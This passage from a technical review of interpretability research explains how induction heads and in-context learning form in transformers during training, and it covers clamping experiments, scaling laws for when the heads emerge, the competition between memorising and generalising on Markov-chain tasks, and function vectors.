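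This suggested preventing the model from relying on those vectors. Active forgetting, a method from earlier research, does this by resetting all token vectors at regular intervals, for example every 1,000 steps. The resets preserved structural in-context learning in small models but stopped the models from memorising words, so Anand and colleagues ended them after an initial period. The models then memorised common words while still using the context for rare and unknown ones. L2 regularisation, which had preserved ordinary in-context learning in 2023, did not have this effect.

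A variant worked on GPT-2 Large, which had already finished pretraining. The researchers trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, temporarily giving about 10% of the tokens random vectors at each step. Accuracy on the arguments with an unknown term rose from 2% to 93%, while accuracy with ordinary letters hardly changed. The same amount of training without the random vectors left accuracy with unknown terms well below chance.

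Further training can also make a language model ignore information in its prompt. Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight facts about where people live. They then put a different, invented city in the prompt and asked where each person lived. The original model gave the invented city all eight times. The fine-tuned model gave it four times, the memorised city twice and a garbled name twice. However, they had trained the model specifically to memorise these facts, so the result does not show that ordinary pretraining has the same effect.

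## 2024 to 2026: how an induction head forms and when

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how in-context learning appears in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a third picture to label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

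With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which raised its accuracy to 50%. After a plateau, accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. The model could also label characters it had not seen in training.

### Holding parts of the model fixed during training

Reddy had recorded which internal measures rose at a similar jump, but these records cannot show which part was delaying the others. Singh and colleagues therefore intervened during training, using a method they call clamping. From the first step, they set some internal values to what a finished induction circuit would produce and let the rest of the model learn. They used a single head in the second layer to keep the circuit simple.

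| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
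| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

Supplying only the attention to the previous token made little difference, although researchers often use that attention pattern to track how far an induction head has formed. Singh and colleagues concluded that the jump comes mainly from three parts that have to develop together:

- The first layer copies each picture to the label that follows it.
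- The second layer matches the new picture with the copied one.
- The second layer copies the label it has found to the output.

Earlier accounts had concentrated on the first two parts and treated copying to the output as easy.

To show how three smoothly learned parts can produce a jump, they used an early form of the 2025 model of fading. The product of three lists of numbers, a, b and c, has to match a target, and the loss is half the squared error. For a simpler version, replace each list with a single number that starts at 0.01 and has a target of 1. Then a grows at a rate of b × c × (1 − abc), and the same holds for the other two. Clamping a number sets it to 1 from the start:

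| Numbers left to learn | Initial rate of growth | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| Two | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| Three | 0.0001 | 98 |

With three numbers to learn, almost all the time goes into the plateau, as in Reddy's model.

Clamping also helped to explain why some data delay the jump. More characters slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models, though they did not train any language models.

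### Why several heads do the same job

When the second layer had its full eight heads, all of them came to behave like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy on its own, as did the other seven together.

The extra heads made learning faster. Singh and colleagues trained the model again with only one second-layer head, using each of the eight in turn. Every version learned the task, but later than the full model. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model. The rest of the order differed, and the second-strongest head in the full model was the third slowest on its own. The heads therefore seem to influence one another's development.

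Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and their roles also overlapped. Each supplied enough information for at least one of the strongest induction heads to do better than guessing. The model therefore had several induction circuits that shared parts.

### From overall counts to counts after a token

The labelling task has one right answer, but in ordinary text many tokens can follow a given word. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied a task with this kind of uncertainty. They generated each training sequence from its own Markov chain, a process that draws the next token with probabilities that depend only on the current one. The probabilities were new for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. Most of the chains used two or three different tokens.

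Take this short sequence of three different tokens:

```
a b a b a c a
```

The token a has been followed by b twice and by c once, so b is the best guess for the next token. A model that goes by overall counts would instead favour a, which fills four of the seven places, even though a has never followed a.

| Strategy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all tokens as equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
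| Use overall counts | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Use counts after a | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Use counts after a, with one added to each | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The last row allows for successors that have not come up yet. If every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, Bayesian inference gives

p(next is j, given current is i) = (times j followed i + 1) / (times anything followed i + k)

where k is the number of different tokens. This is very nearly the best possible prediction once the sequence is reasonably long.

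An induction head can do this counting if it spreads its attention. The first layer records each token's predecessor. The second layer attends equally to every token whose predecessor was *a*. Here those tokens are *b*, *b* and *c*, so the average of their values is two parts *b* to one part *c*. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. The attention in their trained two-layer transformers matched this description, and these models came close to the best possible loss, while one-layer transformers did not.

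The two-layer models learned this in stages. Their predictions first resembled equal probabilities for every token, then the overall token counts. They stayed near the overall counts for a long time, improving only slightly, until the loss dropped again and the predictions came to resemble counts of which tokens had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

To test whether the intermediate stage helped, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which overall counts carry no information. These models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. This suggests that the simpler strategy delays the better one, but the evidence is indirect because the new chains also differed from the old ones in other ways.

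A simplified model with only two sets of weights suggests why the delay occurs. One set determines how far back the first layer attends, and the other determines which tokens the second layer treats as a match. To use overall token counts, the model needs a first layer that attends to the current position and a second layer that matches all tokens equally. For an induction head, the first layer must attend exactly one position back, and the second must match each token only with itself.

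In the first update, the second layer moves towards the right matches, but the first layer mostly learns to attend to the current position. The first layer begins to favour the previous position only in the next update, once the second layer is partly right. If the second layer has changed too little by then, the model ends up using overall counts.

The calculation also predicted that, on the way to the solution, the first layer would come to favour positions three, five and other odd numbers of places back, although only the position one place back is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of what happens. The model probably doesn't account for all of the delay, since it relied on overall counts for much less time than the transformers did.

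When the next token depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages. In the last stage, they also began to use counts of which tokens followed each pair. Transformers with one head per layer never reached that stage.

The hybrid strategy in the experiments on fading, by contrast, had a second layer that in-context learning could reuse. Overall counts leave neither layer in the state an induction head needs, which may be why they delay its formation.

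In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) connect the stages to a competition between two attention patterns in the first layer. A head can attend evenly to the whole sequence, which gives it the overall counts, or only to the previous token. They calculated which pattern a single-layer model should favour for a given amount of training data. With softmax, the favoured pattern switched abruptly at about 300 training sequences, and the loss of conventionally trained models also dropped abruptly. With linear attention, the shift to the previous token was gradual. Softmax may therefore be one reason induction heads form so suddenly. However, the theory covers only the first half of the circuit, and it describes the effect of more data rather than longer training.

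### The output learns before the attention

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues had reported in *Birth of a Transformer* that an induction head forms from the output backwards. Their artificial text followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that within each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were each always followed by a particular character, picked at random for that sequence. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares a trigger to "Avada", which "Kedavra" often follows in texts about Harry Potter. Without triggers, the artificial text would contain too little consistent repetition for an induction head to form.

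A two-layer transformer predicted the token after each trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. When Bietti and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer model on the whole text, it learned the general letter statistics before the induction head formed.

They treat each weight matrix as an associative memory that stores pairs of vectors:

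W = v₁u₁ᵀ + v₂u₂ᵀ + ...

Multiplying W by u₁ gives approximately v₁ if the u vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors with many dimensions are. An induction head needs three such memories. The first layer links each position to the one before it, the second layer links each token to the altered copy of it that the first layer makes, and the output matrix links the token found to a prediction of that token.

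Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps to find the order in which these memories form. The output matrix could learn its pairs while the attention was still untrained, but the attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had. Learning the second layer before the first was also easier than the reverse.

Untrained attention averages the whole sequence, so its output contains a little of every token. Once a trigger's successor has appeared, it is part of that average, and the output matrix can learn from it. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the induction head if they update the output matrix first, then the second layer and then the first. Ordinary training updates all the matrices at once, so the proof does not show that ordinary training follows this order.

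### A theory of the order and the time

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied simultaneous training in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their task, a model sees N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. Items, labels and positions are random vectors with D entries. The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output. It has 28D² weights in total, or 114,688 if D is 64.

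They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the values of D and N. The proof makes three assumptions:

- All weights start at zero.
- Every update uses the average gradient over all possible data instead of a sample.
- Rotating all the item vectors, all the label vectors or all the position vectors does not change how likely the data are.

The proof relies mainly on the rotations. If rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged, the average gradient must stay the same too. A block of weights that no rotation affects must be a multiple of the identity matrix, so a single number describes it. Some blocks for positions need a second number, because each item's position vector has a fixed relation to its label's. Weights from ordinary training on samples also showed the predicted structure.

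Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head:

| Number | What it does | Order | Time to emerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | Outputs the label that the second layer found | First | Proportional to N |
| β | Makes the final item attend to the label that holds a copy of it | Second | Proportional to N² |
| α | Makes each label attend to the item before it | Third | Proportional to N² |

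These numbers correspond to the three in Reddy's formula for the loss. When Musat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner, so those 16 are not needed even while the head is forming.

A second proof, with stricter assumptions, gives the order and times at which the three numbers emerge. A number counts as having emerged when it exceeds one half. The proof assumes that only these numbers can change, and that they start at zero and change continuously. It also assumes that all vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. Even with this last assumption, the task is not trivial, because the position vectors are random and the model cannot solve it by looking at a fixed place.

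How long each stage takes depends on how weak its signal is. Untrained attention returns an average in which the correct label has a share of about 1/N, so γ grows slowly at first. Once γ is in place, the second layer can improve by attending to the right label. But the first layer is still averaging, so each label holds only a faint trace of its item. The two weak signals multiply, making the gradient for β proportional to 1/N². Once both γ and β have emerged, the first layer gets a strong signal and α follows quickly. For large N, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes learning take about four times as long.

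Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar dependence in ordinary two-layer transformers with MLPs. Their models had to look up a token in a list of pairs and return its partner. The time to reach 5% accuracy followed

time ∝ (number of pairs)^2.25 × (vocabulary size)^0.79

Learning took about 4.8 times as long when the number of pairs doubled, and about 1.7 times as long when the vocabulary doubled. The first increase corresponds to an exponent of about 2.3, close to the 2 that Musat and colleagues derived, although their proof does not cover this model or its training method.

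Repetition shortened the plateau before the ability emerged. In a simplified model, a relevant token that appears B times starts with B times as much attention, and the plateau is B times shorter. In the lookup task, repeating the relevant pair in the context made the ability emerge up to about four times faster. Asking about the same two tokens more often across the training data made it emerge about twice as fast.

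Zucchet and colleagues tested all models on lists without repetition and found that too much repetition in training hurt performance. If the queried token usually appears several times with the same partner, a model can choose the most frequent partner in the list, but this shortcut fails when nothing repeats.

### Predicting the time in natural text

Olsson and colleagues had placed the formation of induction heads at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) showed in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the number depends heavily on how developers divide the text into updates. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. For the 35 models in the analysis, they fitted

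updates until emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the batch size, the number of sequences in each update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives

573,800 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 updates

which comes to about 46 million tokens. In three runs with these settings, the heads began to form after about 3,200 updates on average. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, but it increases the number of tokens by about 55%, because each update uses twice as many.

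Model size made no significant difference, even though the largest model had about 140 times as many weights as the smallest. Olsson and colleagues likewise found that models of very different sizes went through the change at about the same point.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of .986. This correlation overstates how well the formula works, because both numbers contain the factor B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained 77 to 93% of the variation. The formula leaves out the learning rate, which was the same for all the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves.

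They count a head as emerging when its prefix-matching score begins to rise, and other criteria give later dates. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens, whereas Niu and colleagues first saw copying at step 1,000. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates induction to about 6 billion tokens in the billion-parameter Pythia model and about 10 billion in an OLMo model of similar size. It also found that the heads responsible changed during the rest of training, and that some dominant heads stopped doing induction, so a model can keep the ability even when individual heads lose it.

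Longer contexts made induction heads emerge after fewer updates, which seems to contradict the theory of Musat and colleagues. In natural text, a longer context makes the right token harder to find, as in the theory, but it also gives each update more tokens to learn from and contains more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues think that the last two effects usually outweigh the first. At the largest context sizes, they saw signs that the trend reversed, though they are not sure why.

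With a context size of 1,024 and a fixed total of one billion training tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, larger batches still made induction heads emerge after fewer updates but did not lower the final loss further.

### Which repetitions matter

Models with context sizes of 16 or less formed no induction heads at all. More than 95% of such short passages contained no repeated pair of tokens, so the model had little to gain from looking for one. To find out how much repetition a model needs, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities, which the following sequence illustrates:

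```
A B C D E F A B E F
```

Four of the ten tokens have occurred before, so the *frequency* of repetition is 0.4. Two of these four, the A and the E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the *reliability* is 0.5.

They generated text from the pair statistics of web text, imposed different values of the two quantities and trained 60 models with a context size of 64. Induction heads formed roughly when

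reliability > 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

Induction heads needed a reliability of about 0.37 to form at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9. Reliability mattered more than frequency, since heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 if reliability was high enough, but never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however often tokens recurred. Near these thresholds, the overall shape of the data also mattered. In a further experiment with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if token frequencies were Zipfian and the tokens fell into groups with similar successors.

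The boundary does not apply directly to real text. In the web text Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token passages have an average reliability of only about 0.07, yet models trained on them formed induction heads. A likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. A character's first name may be followed by the same surname nearly every time, while many different words can follow "the". The artificial text had the same repetition rates for every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic.

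In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each passage of real training text contributed to the formation of particular heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. The top 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these passages were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX typesetting code, database entries and meaningless strings.

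They then retrained the models with changes to at most 10% of the passages. Removing the most influential passages delayed the induction heads or temporarily weakened them, and repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random passages had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, and they still developed to some extent when the models learned from only a random 5% of the passages. The influential passages were spread evenly through the training data. Induction heads therefore seem to form gradually from many ordinary repetitions rather than from a few decisive examples, though repetitive passages speed up the process.

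In-context learning improved when Chen and colleagues strengthened the induction heads in this way and got worse when they weakened them. They regard this as direct causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. But the intervention also changed the training data, and repetitive passages could train other parts of the model to use earlier text. These experiments cannot separate that effect from the contribution of the induction heads.

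## 2024 to 2026: memorising tasks or learning them from context

When every training sequence comes from a new Markov chain, as in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, a model has nothing to memorise and must count which states follow the current one. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, made memorisation possible as well. They drew a fixed set of K chains before training and generated every training sequence from one of them, much as Raventós and colleagues had done with linear rules.

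Each chain had ten states, with randomly drawn probabilities of moving between them. Park and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict each next state in sequences of 512 states, using fresh sequences throughout training. They varied K from 4 to 2,048 and tested the models on sequences from the training chains and from new ones. A model that had memorised its chains would do well only on the training chains, while one that estimated the chain from the sequence would do equally well on both.

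### Four strategies

A memorising model works out which of its K chains probably produced the sequence and uses the probabilities of that chain:

p(next is j) ∝ Σₙ L(chain n) × Tₙ(current → j)

Here Tₙ(i → j) is chain n's probability of moving from state i to state j, and L measures how well the chain fits the sequence. The model can judge the fit from single states or from pairs of neighbouring states:

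single states: L(chain n) = product of πₙ(xₜ) over all positions t

pairs: L(chain n) = product of Tₙ(xₜ₋₁ → xₜ) over all positions t

πₙ(x) is the long-run share of time that chain n spends in state x. A generalising model ignores the training chains and uses only counts from the sequence, either of all states or of the states that followed the current one.

Suppose there are two states, a and b, and two training chains. Chain P moves to a with probability 0.8 from either state, and chain Q switches to the other state with probability 0.9. After the sequence "a b a b a", the four strategies give different answers:

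| Strategy | Reasoning | Probability that b comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise, single states | Chain Q gets 60% of the weight | 0.62 |
| Memorise, pairs | Chain Q gets 96% of the weight | 0.87 |
| Generalise, single states | b fills two of the five places | 0.40 |
| Generalise, pairs | b followed a both times, with one added to each count | 0.75 |

If the sequence came from Q, memorising from pairs is closest to the true probability of 0.9. But a new chain might tend to repeat its current state and produce "a a a a b b b b b". Both P and Q leave b with a probability of at least 0.8, so no mixture of them can give another b a probability above 0.2, whereas pair counts give it 0.83.

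To identify a model's strategy, Park and colleagues shuffled the states in its input. Shuffling preserves the single-state counts but destroys the information in pairs, so it should affect only models that use pairs. They also checked whether the model's predictions on new chains were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of random ones, as they would be if the model had memorised the training chains. The two tests divided the models into four groups according to K and the length of training.

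In models trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly once the number of training chains passed 64. A model trained on 128 chains began to generalise from pairs after about 600 steps, but its error on new chains later rose again, so in-context learning fades on this task too.

Park and colleagues also reproduced a model's predictions almost perfectly as a weighted average of the four strategies. They fitted the weights only on the training chains, and the same weights predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour mixes the strategies, but it does not show that the model contains a separate mechanism for each.

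With vectors four times wider, the model needed 1,024 chains to generalise from pairs, sixteen times as many as before. With only two states per chain, the models hardly ever generalised from pairs, even with 2,048 chains. Both changes make memorising easier, because wider vectors give the model more capacity and fewer states per chain leave it less to store.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

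In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tried to predict a transformer's strategy without looking at its weights. They considered two ideal predictors, M, which knows the training tasks, and G, which knows only the distribution they came from. The transformer's output should then be a weighted average of the two:

prediction = σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G

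η = γ × t^(1 − α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

The function σ turns η into a share between 0 and 1. The first term is the evidence for memorising. ΔL is how much lower M's loss is on the training tasks, and its weight grows with the number of training steps t. The second term is a penalty for M's greater complexity. To estimate the complexities C_M and C_G, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and took the smallest resulting size. M stores every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

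As in the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues proposed, the simpler predictor wins at first and the more accurate one later. The model should switch when η reaches zero:

switching time = (complexity penalty / (γ × ΔL))^(1 / (1 − α))

If α were 0.5, either doubling the penalty or halving M's advantage would make the switch take four times as long to happen. The predicted time therefore grows faster than the number of tasks. If there are so many tasks that M and G make almost the same predictions, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

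Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a labelling task like that of Nguyen and Reddy, and on "balls and urns", a simplified version of the Markov task in which the model sees balls drawn from one of several urns and the order of the balls carries no information. For each set-up, they fitted only α, β and γ to some of the results from 11 training runs, then predicted the rest.

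| Task | Measure of fit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Share of variation explained | 0.97 |
| Labelling | Agreement with the transformer | 0.92 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

This fit is very good given that it uses only three numbers. The weighted average used by Park and colleagues needs new weights for every combination of training time and task diversity, which here would often mean more than 900 numbers per set-up. The predicted switching times were also mostly right, except for the last two, because the models moved towards memorising more slowly than expected.

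But a good fit does not show that transformers weigh complexity this way. Wider MLPs, for example, memorised more, and the formula matched this with a smaller β. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalise complexity less, but β might also shrink if larger models memorise faster. They acknowledge that the size of a compressed program may be a poor guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. The formula has not yet been extended to the four strategies on Markov chains, though they expect this to be straightforward.

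### Tracing the circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside models trained on the Markov task. Their transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and saw sequences of up to 256 states. It used the same four strategies, and they traced a circuit for each:

1. They drew the network as a graph with 23 connections, treating a head's queries, keys and values separately.
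2. They ran the model on 512 sequences and saved the vector passing along each connection.
3. They replaced the vector on one connection with its average over the sequences, measured how much the predictions changed, and repeated this for every connection.
4. They kept the connections with large effects and cut all the others at once.
5. They added and removed single connections to check whether the circuit was missing anything or contained anything unnecessary.

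The fourth step tests whether the connections are enough on their own, as Bakalova and colleagues had tested in a language model. In this study, the remaining circuits kept much of the models' performance. However, the memorising circuits came from models trained on 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the circuit for memorising from pairs needed many more connections to work well.

The model that generalises from pairs contains a statistical induction head, as Edelman and colleagues' models do. Its second head receives its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP, although an induction head does not need an MLP. A search limited to direct connections between heads could therefore have missed much of this circuit.

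### How a model recognises a memorised chain

When a model memorises from pairs, its first head also attends to the previous state, but its second head does not look for matches. Instead, it averages information from the whole sequence:

φ = (1 / n) × Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first MLP *encodes* each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ, and the second head *pools* these vectors into their average, φ. The second MLP, ψ, *decodes* φ and the current state sₙ into probabilities for the next state. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it indicates to the second MLP which chain the sequence comes from. This fits an earlier finding by Park and colleagues, who could reconstruct the training chains from MLP neurons when a model was memorising but not when it was generalising from pairs.

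The first MLP is necessary because it can give each pair of states its own vector. Attention alone can only add a vector for the first state to a vector for the second. The vectors for "aa" and "bb" would then have the same sum as those for "ab" and "ba", so a chain that repeats its states would look the same as one that alternates between them.

If φ determines which chain the model follows, replacing it should make the model follow another chain. Gibson and colleagues tested this with activation patching, copying the second head's output at every position from a sequence of chain A into a run on a sequence of chain B. The model then continued B's sequence with A's probabilities. For example, if state 3 usually leads to 7 in A and to 5 in B, the patched model predicts 7 after each 3 in B's sequence. This is strong evidence because the patch changed the predictions in the way the explanation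 requires, rather than just disrupting them.

The second MLP could use either the chain's identity or the pair counts, so we can't tell from the patch alone which of them φ encodes. Gibson and colleagues therefore trained linear decoders to read both from φ. They found that φ encoded the chain's identity rather than the counts, as long as there were not too many chains for the model's width.

The same kind of circuit can also generalise without an induction head. When a stripped-down version was trained on very many chains, it came close to the best generalising loss. For this, φ needed about 100 numbers, enough to hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities. A full transformer of about that width could do the same when its second head was forced to average evenly. So a model can predict as if it were counting pairs without containing an induction head.

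### The first threshold: about 94 chains

The number of training chains determines which strategies a model goes through:

| Number of chains | At first | Next | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Generalises from single states | Memorises from single states | Memorises from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises from single states | Generalises from pairs | Memorises from pairs |
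| Above about 7,000 | Generalises from single states | Generalises from pairs | Keeps generalising |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race, as Nguyen and Reddy had done on their labelling task. Suppose the model mixes the outputs of two developing circuits:

prediction = θ × (circuit 1) + (1 − θ) × (circuit 2)

Training shifts θ towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. The other circuit then contributes less to the output and receives a smaller gradient, so an early lead tends to grow. With more chains, memorising takes longer, but the induction head forms in about the same time.

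The outcomes near the threshold fit this explanation. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Two interventions tested the race between the two circuits more directly. Gibson and colleagues first cut the gradient for the first head's attention to the previous state to a tenth. This slowed the formation of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. They then gave the second MLP the true identity of the chain, which sped up memorising and raised the threshold about tenfold. In further checks, neither intervention much changed how fast the other circuit formed.

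### The second threshold: about 7,000 chains

Between the thresholds, a model stops using the induction head because memorising eventually predicts the training chains better. Gibson and colleagues calculated that, with 128 chains, memorising from pairs comes close to its best performance after roughly 100 states. Counting pairs needs sequences of about 10,000 states to do comparably well, far more than the 256 used in training.

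They estimated the second threshold by measuring how long models kept generalising before their training loss fell below the best that a generalising strategy can achieve. Apart from an offset, this time grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, the wait is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and a hundred times as long with 6,400. A separate estimate used the share of chains that the models memorised, which began to fall at about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, so the threshold is much less certain than the first.

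Capacity is a plausible reason for such a limit. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while the transformer has only about 91,000 weights. In the stripped-down memorising circuit, the decoder was the main bottleneck. Removing one of its hidden layers lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. A larger φ raised the threshold. Retrieving a chain's probabilities therefore seems harder for the model than recognising the chain.

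### How the induction head gets started

To study how generalising from pairs begins, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a few numbers. The two most important are δ, how strongly the first head favours the previous state, and β, how strongly the second head favours positions where the first head has recorded the current state. An induction head needs both to be large. If only their product mattered, the gradient for both would be zero when both are zero, and making both negative would help as much as making both positive.

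In practice, two small statistical biases push both numbers in the right direction. One affects δ. Because some states tend to repeat, the next state is the same as the one before the current state about 10.8% of the time, slightly more than the average of 10%. Attending a little more to the previous state therefore helps even before the second head can match anything, although this first improvement comes through a route that the finished induction head does not use.

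The other bias concerns β. At first, the first head simply averages all the states so far, so at position i each of them has a share of 1/i. A position just after an earlier occurrence of the current state is certain to have that state in its average, which gives it slightly more of it than other positions. The second head gains by favouring such positions. Added up over a sequence of N states, these small shares come to

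H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N ≈ log N

Early in training, the two numbers grow at approximately these rates:

rate of change of β ≈ I × H / (3N)

rate of change of δ ≈ F / (3N)

I and F are positive and depend only on the kind of chain. Because of the factor H, β grows faster in long sequences and largely determines how long the plateau lasts:

time ∝ N / H ≈ N / log N

Increasing the number of states from 256 to 512 should make the plateau about 80% longer. Once β and δ are large enough, softmax amplifies their effect and the loss drops suddenly.

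Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removes the bias for δ. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time, and δ grew with the square of time because δ now depended on β.

The time law held in the simplified model and in a less simplified transformer trained with plain gradient descent to predict only the last state. Training on every position changed the law to N / (log N)², again as predicted. With the AdamW optimiser and training on every position, the time hardly depended on sequence length, probably because AdamW rescales the gradients. The law also failed with rotary position encoding, which represents positions by rotating the queries and keys. The transformer whose circuits they traced used both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the law does not describe its training.

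### Why another set-up gave a quadratic law

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the time an induction head took to emerge grew with the square of the number of item-label pairs. The main difference from the chain task is probably repetition. The queried item appears only once among the pairs, while the current state of a ten-state chain has already occurred about N/10 times after N steps.

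| | Item-label pairs | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier matches | One | About N/10 |
| Trace of the match left by the first head | About 1/N | About 1/i at position i |
| Attention from the untrained second head | About 1/N | About 1/N per position |
| Gradient for matching | About 1/N² | About (log N) / N |

The logarithm comes from matches early in the sequence, where each state makes up a larger share of the average. The quadratic proof excludes these matches because its query is always about the last pair.

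Gibson and colleagues' theory supports this explanation. With C states per chain, I is roughly 1/C, so the time is proportional to N × C / log N. If the number of states grew with the sequence length, each state would recur about equally often at any length, and the time would grow as N² / log N, which is close to the quadratic law. The two papers also differ in their loss functions and in how the model starts out, but the comparison suggests they describe the same mechanism with different amounts of repetition. In both, the second head's matching at first grows faster than the first head's attention to the previous position.

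### Whether speed and complexity compete as explanations

The two accounts largely answer different questions. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a model would adopt one strategy over another and deliberately leave out how training produces that outcome. Gibson and colleagues identify the circuits and what determines how fast they form. The accounts often predict the same result because memorising more chains requires a more complex solution that takes longer to learn.

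The two explanations differ at the first threshold. Slowing the induction head doubled the threshold without changing how well the two strategies fit the data or how complex they are. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could match this only with newly fitted values of α, β and γ. It also gives a single prediction for a given number of tasks and training steps, so it cannot explain why runs with 94 chains split into two groups. Speed therefore better explains which strategy the model uses at first. The tenfold shift is weaker evidence, because telling the model which chain it is seeing also makes memorising simpler.

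Speed alone, however, does not explain why a model later stops using a working induction head, so Gibson and colleagues also rely on the lower loss of memorising. The trade-off between fit and complexity also applies to models without induction heads. On the balls-and-urns task, a one-layer transformer that never formed them still generalised first and memorised later.

The accounts may also disagree about what happens when there are very many tasks. Gibson and colleagues expect models to keep generalising indefinitely once there are too many chains to store. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models kept moving slowly towards memorising even at high task diversity, contrary to Raventós and colleagues' conclusion, and they expect this to stop only if memorising no longer has an advantage. Much longer training on well over 7,000 chains could show whether models never memorise that many or just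 take much longer to do so.

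## 2023 to 2026: tasks that copying cannot solve

The following prompt sets an abstractive task, one whose answer does not appear in the text:

```
Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:
```

An induction head has nothing useful to copy here, because "Egypt" does not appear earlier in the prompt, and copying from a similar example would give "Athens" or "Beijing". The model has to get "Cairo" from its weights. The examples only indicate that the answer should be Egypt's capital rather than, say, its currency. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that carries this information.

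### Extracting a function vector

As a first test, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many prompts about antonyms. They added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word without any examples. The model gave the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

To get a stronger effect, they searched for the attention heads responsible:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for one task.
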